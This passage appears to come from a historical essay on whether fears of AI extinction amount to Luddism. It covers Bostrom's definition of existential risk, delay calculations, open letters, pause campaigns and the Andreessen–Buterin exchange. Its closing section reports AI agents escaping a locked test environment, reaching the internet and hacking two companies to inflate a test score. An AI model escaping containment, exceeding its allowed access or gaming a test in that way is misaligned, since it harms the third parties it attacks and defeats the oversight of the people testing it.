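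He responded by deciding to go "full steam ahead on AI" to have it before nanotechnology arrived. He later admitted that he had already been planning to build AI and had found a new reason to do so. It was some time before he concluded that the decision had been a mistake.

His story is good evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they never liked technology. In 2008 he still thought his younger self had been broadly right about the people who stood in the way of progress. His story doesn't show that his fear is correct, since someone who was badly wrong as an enthusiast can be wrong again, but it does show how easily people who love a technology can fit a new danger into their existing plans.

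### Why giving up technology counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. His 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could die out. It could survive but never reach "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects.

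He calls the second class permanent stagnation. The cause could be a collapse from which nobody recovers or a stable world government that blocks new technology. In 2002 he had imagined a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to stay in power.

In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) gives five reasons for not stopping technological progress. One is that giving up advanced technology for ever would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably. The others are that some technologies protect people from nature or from other technologies, that people have aims besides avoiding extinction, that an attempt to stop progress would probably fail and might cause conflict, and that there are cheaper ways to reduce the risk. He still thinks it sensible to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

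Bostrom's definition of existential risk distinguishes concern about such risks from opposition to technology, but only for people who accept the whole definition. Under it, a peaceful farming civilisation that lasted a billion years would count as a disaster comparable with extinction, because it would never create the vast numbers of long and happy lives that Bostrom thinks advanced technology could support. Many people will find that hard to believe. Somebody who fears extinction but would not mind stagnation does not have this reason to object to a permanent halt in technological development.

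The definition also permits some permanent bans, such as one on nerve gas, because humanity can reach technological maturity without using it. But Bostrom counts the ability to build superintelligent minds as part of technological maturity, so a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would probably count as stagnation.

He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not the human species. People could turn into another species, or replace themselves with intelligent machines, without a catastrophe, provided their successors lived well enough. He even suggests that permanently preventing people from transforming human nature might be a catastrophe. Joy had feared that people who moved their minds into machines would stop being human. The two men might therefore disagree about whether humanity had died out after the same events.

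### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposed trying to change the order in which inventions arrive, rather than stopping technology or letting all of it advance at the same speed. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. A town worried about fire might likewise set up a fire brigade before allowing a fireworks factory to open.

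The Transhumanist FAQ applies the idea to the three fields that worried Joy. In nanotechnology, engineers should have working defences before many governments or groups can make weapons. In biotechnology, governments should support vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective clothing, sensors and diagnostic tests, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In AI, once machines come close to human ability, people should promote systems that are friendly to humans and prevent unreliable ones. Bostrom also wanted the builders of a superintelligence to make a strong case, before running it, that doing so would be safer than the alternatives. That is an exit condition, although he does not say who would judge whether the builders had met it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, later based his programme of "defensive acceleration" on a similar idea.

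Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones is difficult because many are both. Bostrom himself describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He also recommends developing surveillance to help governments enforce safety rules, but in one of his disaster scenarios, surveillance keeps a tyrannical world government in power.

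Choosing the right order also requires predictions that may be wrong. In 2002 and 2003 Bostrom thought it best to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help defend against nanomachines, but nanomachines could do little to make superintelligence safer. The young Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion. More than twenty years later, nobody can build the nanomachines they feared, while AI has advanced enormously. Anyone who followed their advice would have hurried to build one dangerous technology as protection against another that still does not exist. Bostrom could reply that people would have had to face superintelligence eventually, but this does not explain why they should have faced it sooner.

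The third difficulty is enforcement. Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a perfect ban on a technology with great commercial potential, and a single breach could be fatal if the technology were nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild. If some countries refused to regulate such machines, he argued, other countries should first try persuasion. If that failed, they would be justified in using force, even against a country that had attacked nobody, because developing the technology without adequate regulation would endanger everyone.

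He had in mind an extreme case in which inaction would very probably lead to extinction. Still, he wanted to cure ageing and settle other planets, yet he was willing to consider war over one technology, which would have involved far more force than the machine-breakers of 1812 used.

If no one can reliably ban a military technology, the FAQ suggests helping "countries we regard as responsible" develop it faster than their likely enemies. Most governments regard themselves as responsible, so this advice could easily encourage the arms races that Bostrom also feared.

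### How much delay is worth accepting

Like More, Bostrom worried about the people who would die during a delay. The FAQ puts the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, so delaying life extension by one week would result in about a million deaths. Bostrom asked people who favour bans or moratoria to consider this carefully.

In the same year he published a calculation that makes delay look far more acceptable. It implies that cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years. The cluster of galaxies around our own contains about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing the chance of more than 10 trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that the future lasts one billion years and that each year is equally valuable. A delay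 of 10 million years would then lose 1 per cent of the future's value, and cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would, on average, save the same amount.

This calculation assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones, and that a civilisation that started late would do just as well. It also assumes that nothing else would destroy humanity during the wait, which is much harder to believe. An existential risk of 10 to 20 per cent a century is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. If half of that came from dangers that the delay would not reduce, 10 to 20 years of waiting would cancel a gain of one percentage point. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence against the dangers that accumulate during a delay. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a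 rational gamble for humanity.

For people alive today, a delay of ten million years, or even two hundred, would be the same as a permanent ban. People who care most about humanity's technological future can therefore support a halt that none of their contemporaries could distinguish from opposition to the technology.

The answer is very different if only people now alive count, as in the earlier estimate for a ten-year halt to the technologies Joy feared. At the FAQ's death rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, so reducing the risk by one point would be worth a delay of about a year and a half.

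Like the earlier estimate, this one generously assumes that the technology would prevent every death from its first day. It also counts an elderly person's death the same as a child's, and assumes that a year's halt would delay the technology by exactly a year. If the technology could prevent only one death in five, a one-point reduction in risk would be worth more than seven years of delay. This comparison is relevant only if the delay makes the technology safer.

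### Bostrom's later view of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question with mathematical models that again considered only the effects on people now alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway.

His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive now would live another 40 years on average without it. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the chance would have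 to be below one in three.

A choice between now and never makes the case for launching look stronger than it is, because people could also wait for safety research. In Bostrom's next model, p is the chance of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

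or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. It follows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, people should wait about eight months, and from 50 per cent a little over nine years. If research halved the risk every year, they should wait until it was down to about 3 per cent.

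A 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is far below 97 per cent, but it is still enormous, and probably too high even if only living people count. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual death rate for the next few years, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent.

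The results of these calculations differ mainly because of who counts and how quickly people die during the wait.

| Assumptions | Delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| All future people count, and nothing else threatens humanity | About 10 million years |
| All future people count, and other dangers add 0.1 points of risk a year | 10 years |
| Only living people count, and the technology would prevent one death in five | About 7 years |
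| Only living people count, and the technology would prevent every death | About a year and a half |
| As in the row above, but one person in forty dies each year, as in Bostrom's model | About 5 months |

Bostrom's later models allow for the possibility that safety research might speed up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore expects a short pause at that stage to achieve more than a longer one beforehand, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to their interests would shorten the pause.

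He also lists ways in which a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military laboratories, or the system for enforcing the pause might become tyrannical. A temporary pause might also become permanent, even if everyone sincerely intended to end it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they would rather wait a few more decades, and by then their successors will have the same reasons for waiting.

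The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for accelerating AI that he found in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note posted with the paper, he explained that he had also meant to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had left that for future work. One reader feared that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Someone who was apparently Bostrom replied in the paper's discussion that counting only living people, as the paper does, was not the view he would endorse all things considered. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because they were the reason his 2003 calculation favoured safety so strongly.

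### Verdoux's pessimistic case for development

Bostrom was hopeful about what technology could achieve, but people can support developing it without sharing his hope. Verdoux (2009) argues in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that technology has not made life better overall, that the future looks bleak, and that people should develop radical new technologies anyway. He calls this position "rational capitulationism".

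Verdoux cites anthropologists who think people became less healthy when they took up farming about 12,000 years ago, and that most people's health did not recover until the twentieth century. He also argues that enthusiasts count the problems technology solves but forget the ones it causes. For example, if engineers build a shield against grey goo, people will celebrate it as progress, although it will only make them about as safe as they were before anyone could make grey goo.

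Verdoux's evidence that the danger is growing is weaker. He counts 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 paper and says that only one or two of them existed before 1945. But the number of categories depends on how finely the subject is divided, and four of Bostrom's are called "something unforeseen". The list also includes natural disease and hostile aliens, which are risks that did not begin in 1945. Verdoux then compares estimates by different people for different periods, such as Leslie's 30 per cent over five centuries and Rees's 50 per cent over one. These estimates show that several thoughtful people were worried, but they do not show that the risk was rising.

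Verdoux accepts that the transhumanist programme would make humanity more likely to destroy itself, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative would be worse. He argues that if governments banned genetic engineering, amateurs would continue it in secret, as brewers did when the United States prohibited alcohol, and would be more dangerous than professionals in a controlled laboratory. Allowing new machines but forbidding changes to human beings would leave the machines just as dangerous. A return to hunting and gathering would cause immense suffering.

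His comparison of risks depends heavily on Kurzweil's claim that bans drive work underground, which is truer of brewing than of work that needs expensive equipment. He also doubts that differential technological development can do much about dangers nobody has foreseen. Supporters of the petrol car, for example, once argued that it would reduce pollution by clearing the streets of horse manure.

Verdoux judges technology much more harshly than Joy does, yet Joy wanted to give up far more of it. A person can therefore believe that technology has made life worse and will probably end badly without opposing its development. If we classified Verdoux and Joy by whether they like modern technology, we would put them on the wrong sides of the dispute over relinquishment.

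### The complaint that the field is too fond of technology

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its most influential school, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", combined transhumanism with the moral views that people should maximise total well-being and that effects on the far future matter most. They thought a small and unrepresentative group had built its idea of a good future into the definition of existential risk. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from that vision, and the public to have a greater say in which risks society should take.

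They also complained that this school treats technological progress as close to inevitable, and so pays too little attention to stopping or slowing it. This is almost the opposite of the charge of Luddism. The complaint is partly right about differential technological development, which already assumes that governments can slow dangerous technologies. A government that can delay a technology for thirty years may be able to stop it, so the field needs a better reason for ruling this out than a general belief that technology can't be stopped.

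Defenders can reply that hardly anyone needs a theory of transhumanism to object to a catastrophe that would kill them and everyone else. The criticism is much stronger against treating stagnation as a catastrophe than against trying to prevent extinction. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that the moral questions were unsettled and that his rule of prioritizing existential risk was not absolute. Consulting the public would not necessarily lead to more caution, because voters who want cures for themselves and their parents may accept risks that a philosopher thinking about the next billion years would not.

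Other critics suspect that talk of risk protects the transhumanist project from criticism. If debate focuses on how to make superintelligence safe, fewer people will ask whether anybody should build it, and those who want to build it can present themselves as the responsible ones. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the movement to build human-level AI uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. The early history gives this suspicion some support. The FAQ lists superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction and, two pages later, as a technology "especially worth promoting". Yudkowsky first responded to the danger of nanotechnology by working faster on AI.

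But warning people that a project may kill them is a risky way to protect it, since they may ban it. The suspicion also cannot explain people who, like Yudkowsky, began by wanting superintelligence and eventually demanded a halt. Even where the suspicion about someone's motives is correct, the danger may still be real.

Some transhumanists thought that Bostrom had become too cautious. An essay on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, called his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". A longer extract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation objected that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity, and concentrates on preventing the worst outcomes. Treating risk as an opportunity is reasonable in most cases, because people who take a chance and lose can usually try again, but nobody could try again after extinction.

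## Warnings about AI and the charge of Luddism, 2014 to 2024

In 2014 the fear that AI could end humanity reached a wide public. Bostrom published a book about it, *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Little more than a year later, a Washington think tank gave them a prize for Luddism. Hardly anyone who voiced this fear then wanted to slow AI down. By 2023 thousands of people did, which made the charge of Luddism harder to answer.

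### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with extreme risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in the first days of 2015. A week later it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories thought AI might help end disease and poverty. They asked for more research on making AI systems reliable, so that they do what people want. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to stop or slow AI development.

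Many of the letter's signatories were building AI themselves. They included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Facebook's head of AI research, Google's head of research, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, four days after the letter appeared Musk gave $10 million to fund the research it called for.

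### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank that promotes new technology. In December 2015 it named ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who want "a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". Its candidates were:

- "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets
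- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- governments that protected taxi drivers from ride-sharing
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- states that limited automatic number-plate readers
- states that banned red-light cameras
- California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driving licences
- Wyoming, for outlawing "citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for its rules on broadband

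These candidates had little in common except that each had delayed, or might delay, something new. Those protecting taxi drivers were defending a trade, as the framework knitters had done, while opponents of number-plate readers were defending privacy. According to ITIF, the previous year's winners were the states that had stopped Tesla from selling its cars. ITIF had therefore treated Musk's company as a victim of Luddism the year before it called Musk a Luddite.

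In January 2016 ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had won with 27 per cent of the public vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said that hardly anyone did more than Musk to advance AI research. But he thought they had given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse.

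Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) gives ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Musk was not seeking to hold AI back, so the award fits him only if a Luddite is anyone whose words happen to hold a technology back.

### Judging a warning by its effects

Atkinson argued that AI would raise productivity and wages, so society should speed it up. He also argued that talk of doom frightens politicians and the public into supporting less research, investment and use. On this view, the warnings do harm whatever the speaker's motive. This is a better argument than name-calling because it can be right even if the people giving the warnings love technology.

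The charge of Luddism implies that warnings about AI reduce investment in it, but the early evidence was against this. Three days after the nominations, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who led the Future of Life Institute, published a reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of warnings. The largest new commitment was a billion dollars for the research company OpenAI, and much of that came from Musk. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, so its growth does not prove they were harmless. But if we judge people by their effect on AI research, as Atkinson proposed, Musk was one of its greatest benefactors.

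Atkinson feared that warnings about AI would cost the industry money, but other critics have said that such warnings help it. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reports that when the Future of Life Institute published another letter in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender complained that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. The effects of a warning are evidently hard to predict, so they are a poor reason for telling people to keep quiet.

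Atkinson's argument also leaves out the harm that silence could do if the warning is true, which could be far greater than the loss of a few research grants. He could ignore this harm because he was sure that machines with superhuman abilities were "a long, long way off", and he said that this should not be debatable. Russell and Tegmark answered that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve, so a distant danger could still be a reason to start work.

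In ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a critic of the award asked whether supporters of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol that protects the ozone layer, were Luddites too, since they had deliberately held back particular technologies. The critic agreed with ITIF that many alarms, such as those about modified crops and vaccines, are unfounded, but thought the honest response was to point out the errors.

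Atkinson's test is more useful for judging proposals than warnings, because slowing research is the whole purpose of a halt but only a possible side effect of saying that AI is dangerous. Anyone who proposes a halt should expect to have to justify delaying new medicines and wage gains.

### The comparison with engineering safety

Russell and Tegmark called their concern "not Luddism, but common sense". They compared AI researchers who opposed autonomous weapons with the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields flourished afterward. They also argued that safety research protects the field of AI, because a small disaster could destroy public confidence and slow progress far more than any open letter.

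Russell had good reason to see himself as an insider, since he co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that researchers should stop treating AI like an alien spaceship that has landed and now needs to be made safe. He wanted the field to become more like aviation and nuclear power, and to build systems that are safe by construction.

The comparison is a good reply to the charge of Luddism, because nobody calls an aircraft inspector a Luddite, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, which would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone. Nuclear power might be Atkinson's best example, because protest and regulation helped to keep it far smaller in the United States than experts had expected. Nobody knows how to build today's most capable AI systems so that they are safe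 by construction, so a government that strictly enforced Russell's standard would have to stop companies from building them, even if its inspectors did not oppose AI.

In 2015 Russell and Tegmark said that their movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research". In 2023 Tegmark's institute asked for a slowdown in AI research, and Russell signed the request.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

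Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI and surveys researchers about it, helped make the idea of slowing AI development respectable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complained that people who feared extinction had spent years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but had hardly considered asking anyone to build it more slowly. She thought one reason was that people who appreciate what technology has done for them find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". She also quoted Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and feared that AI researchers would come to see people like him as enemies or Luddites. Reluctance to be associated with Luddism had therefore kept some worried people from discussing a slowdown, regardless of its merits.

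Grace replied that refusing to build a machine that will probably destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. The comparison is fair if the machine is that dangerous, but people who think AI is safe will feel that she is refusing something harmless.

Her evidence that a slowdown is possible is stronger. She listed technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons even though they were probably valuable, including nuclear power, human cloning, gene drives (genes engineered to spread through wild populations) and geoengineering. Kaczynski and More had both doubted that society could do this. But her list also shows that people sometimes restrain the wrong technology. It includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

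She then questioned the belief that rival countries are bound to race. In her simplest model, two countries each have ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a country that builds it alone takes everything the other has. But if either country builds AI, there is some chance, say 50 per cent, that both lose everything. The average results for each country are then as follows.

| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
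|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by copying the other. With the same numbers, both should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and neither should ever build if it is above 90 per cent.

Grace admits that she made the numbers up, and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, a country whose rival holds back should hold back too once the risk passes about 8 per cent. But a country certain that its rival will build should also build unless the risk is above 90 per cent, assuming, as the model does, that a second builder adds no danger. More's warning about unilateral disarmament therefore still holds, but his claim that worldwide restraint is practically impossible looks weaker, because under these assumptions each country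 would prefer restraint if it could trust the other.

Grace used "slowing down" to cover a general fall in the pace of AI research, a shift from riskier work to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of system until people could be confident they were safe. She also argued that regulators would not need to understand AI to slow it, because even clumsy rules would do so. That may be true, but clumsy rules would also slow the specialised medical AI she hoped would continue. She feared only some kinds of AI, yet was willing to accept rules that would obstruct the whole field. She was tentative about all these points, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the idea of slowing AI down.

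### The letter asking for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released a week earlier, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they called on governments to impose it if the developers could not arrange it quickly.

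The signatories had a narrow target. They said they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and they hoped people would spend a long "AI summer" enjoying the systems that already existed. Their reasons were more mixed. They feared losing control of civilisation to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they also worried about propaganda and asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", a concern familiar to the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire.

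It was unclear what would end the pause. The signatories asked for six months, a short delay that would do little harm. But they also wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and they did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready. Supporters could therefore see the pause as brief, while opponents could reasonably expect it to last for years.

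Much of the opposition concerned lost benefits. The economic newsletter *No to the AI Pause* argued that AI might end half a century of slow productivity growth, and recalled that in 1939 Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to start nuclear research, not to delay it. A writer in Mindplex, a magazine about future technology, thought open and decentralised projects should respond to the big companies by building human-level AI first. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

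In May 2023 a group of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy, so people racing to build AI could sign it too, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other risks from AI were just as important and much more urgent. The paper, which was not a defense of the industry, argued that talk of a rogue machine distracted people from the harm that careless or malicious people could do with AI.

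### Andreessen's enemies and Buterin's exception

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now runs the investment firm a16z, opposed any slowdown in AI development. In a June 2023 essay for the firm, he argued that human intelligence had given people everything from medicine to philosophy and had lifted them out of mud huts. He expected AI to add to that intelligence and so improve life in the same way.

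In October Andreessen went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports that he listed the ideas he considered enemies, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and "de-growth", the view that economies should shrink. He described them all as names for a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life".

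That description is wrong about existential risk. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and his definition counts a permanent end to technological progress as a catastrophe. In 2023 he said it would be tragic if humanity never built human-level AI. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, people who worry about extinction commonly agree with him. Andreessen's list included both people who want the economy to shrink and people who hope to settle the galaxy. He could have argued, as Atkinson did, that both groups slow technology in practice, but in the manifesto he accuses them of sharing a purpose.

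Marc Andreessen's strongest point was his belief that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He called holding it back "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he would have had a powerful case if he had kept to the lives AI could save and left out the list of enemies. But by his reasoning, rushing AI would also be murder if people died as a result, so the charge doesn't help us judge which mistake is more likely. It also matters which AI would save the lives, because a system that designs drugs or steers a car may not need to be capable of threatening everyone.

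Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology is wonderful and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies and deserved unique caution, because it is a new kind of mind that could surpass people. He proposed defensive acceleration, a version of differential technological development in which society speeds up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and avoids concentrating power. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* explains that he did not want to give governments control of AI in return for their protection.

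Better vaccines and air filters would help against a plague designed with AI, but it is much less clear what would defend people against a hostile superintelligence. Spreading power widely, as Buterin wanted, also makes it harder to keep dangerous tools from the few people who would misuse them. Still, Andreessen's list does not allow for a position like Buterin's. He wanted nearly all technology to move faster, but made an exception for AI.

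### More and Wood on how to count the risk

In 2023 Max More, who had attacked Joy's proposal in 2000, published an article called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He borrowed the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that AI would have to meet to cause a catastrophe. It would have to be really intelligent, pursue its own goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. More argued that all eight must be true, so their probabilities should be multiplied. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the result is about 0.4 per cent.

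David Wood (2023), a fellow transhumanist, argued in *The rise of AI* that the probabilities should be added rather than multiplied, because AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways and each one raises the total risk. Somebody might hack it or configure it badly, its designers might make a mistake, or several AI systems might interact in unexpected ways.

Each man was right about part of the calculation. We should multiply the probabilities of the steps within one path to failure, because every step has to happen. We should add the probabilities of separate paths, at least roughly, because any one of them is enough. If there are five separate paths and each needs three steps, each with a 30 per cent chance, then each path has a probability of 2.7 per cent and together they come to about 13 per cent.

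More's list also has faults. It requires a unique AI, but several AIs could cause a catastrophe. The conditions are also not independent, because a machine that is intelligent, deceptive and able to improve itself is much more likely to be uncontrollable. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance that all of them are true is 43 per cent. Wood's method can make catastrophe seem too likely, because an imaginative person can always think of another way to fail.

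More also complained that precautionary rules forbid trial and error, and so prevent people from learning. Wood agreed that society should tolerate local failures and learn from them, but not failures that could ruin everyone. He rejected the choice between giving up advanced AI and rushing ahead. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river and should look for a good place to build a bridge. He did not say how long they should look. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, in a debate with Yudkowsky in January 2026, returned to his old argument that people die of ageing while advanced AI is delayed.

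### What the record of technology can predict

Many of these quarrels rest on an argument from experience. Technology has mostly been good, and people who predicted disaster have mostly been wrong, so AI will probably be good too. The argument uses two reference classes, the statistical term for groups of past cases used to forecast a new one. These are technologies and predictions of doom, and they need separate answers.

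Reason (2023) relied on failed predictions when it opposed the six-month pause. S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had forecast that three-quarters of all animal species would die out before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. These failures are good reasons to distrust confident experts, but neither man was warning about a new technology, and some people who did give such warnings were right. Doctors who opposed leaded petrol in the 1920s were right that it was poisonous, and governments took about half a century to act.

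Every extinction warning in history has turned out false, but nobody would be alive to record a true one. Survivors would see the same record whether their world had been very dangerous or very safe. The record is more informative about smaller disasters, because people live to count those.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that "technology" is too mixed a category to forecast from. It includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have almost nothing in common except that people made them. She said people who praise technology's record also tend to leave out nerve gas and nuclear bombs, which they classify as weapons. AI is a technology, but she thought we could just as accurately call it a weapon or an alien mind, and each label would lead to a different forecast. She wanted people, including those who think technology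 is generally bad, to examine how AI might do harm instead of arguing about its category.

Her critics replied that a general rule is useful even when it has exceptions. For example, most people think lying is wrong and demand a strong reason for any exception. One critic added that many people are pessimistic about every new technology while happily using the previous decade's technology, so some of the fear of AI probably comes from habit. Another argued that a broad category gives a more reliable forecast because it contains more cases, and that nobody can do better until superintelligent AI exists and can be tested.

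An example with invented numbers shows why the general rule that most technologies turn out well should affect how we judge a warning, but does not justify ignoring it. Suppose that 95 in every 100 technologies turn out well, and that leading builders warn of catastrophe for one in 100 good technologies and one in five bad ones. Among 10,000 technologies, 95 good ones and 100 bad ones would then receive such a warning. Hearing the warning should therefore raise our estimate that a technology is bad from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. If we had ignored the general rule and started from even odds, we would have reached 95 per cent.

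More cases make a better forecast only if they are relevant. Suppose history contains 1,000 important technologies, none of which caused extinction. If each had carried a 0.3 per cent risk, humanity would have had only about one chance in 20 of surviving them all, so a higher risk for a typical technology is hard to believe. But suppose only five of the 1,000 could conceivably have killed everyone. Even if each of those had carried a 45 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all five would still have been about one in 20. The clean record therefore almost rules out a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI if AI is like technology in general, but it is very weak evidence about the risk if AI is like the five.

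Grace appealed to a different general rule. She thought that slowing down dangerous technology usually turns out well, while racing to build it makes sense only under complicated theories that may be wrong. Both sides therefore claim that experience favours them and that the other side needs special evidence. They disagree about whether AI is dangerous, which neither rule can establish.

Agreeing that AI will probably be good would not settle whether to launch it. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of making everyone's life a tenth better and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On average, people would gain 9 per cent of the value of a life and lose 10 per cent, so they should not launch it yet. If the technology instead doubled the value of everyone's life, the same risk would be worth taking, at least for people who ignore future generations. But if a few years of safety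 work could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, even someone who expected the larger benefit might prefer to wait.

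## Campaigns to ban or slow advanced AI, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for at least some delay in AI development. Members of Congress had gone much further, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence and imprison some offenders for up to 20 years. Nearly everyone who made such demands said they welcomed other technologies, and usually most AI too. Whether a demand still addresses one danger or has become a rejection of the technology depends on how much it would forbid and what would allow work to resume.

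### Slowing down without stopping

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress, later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

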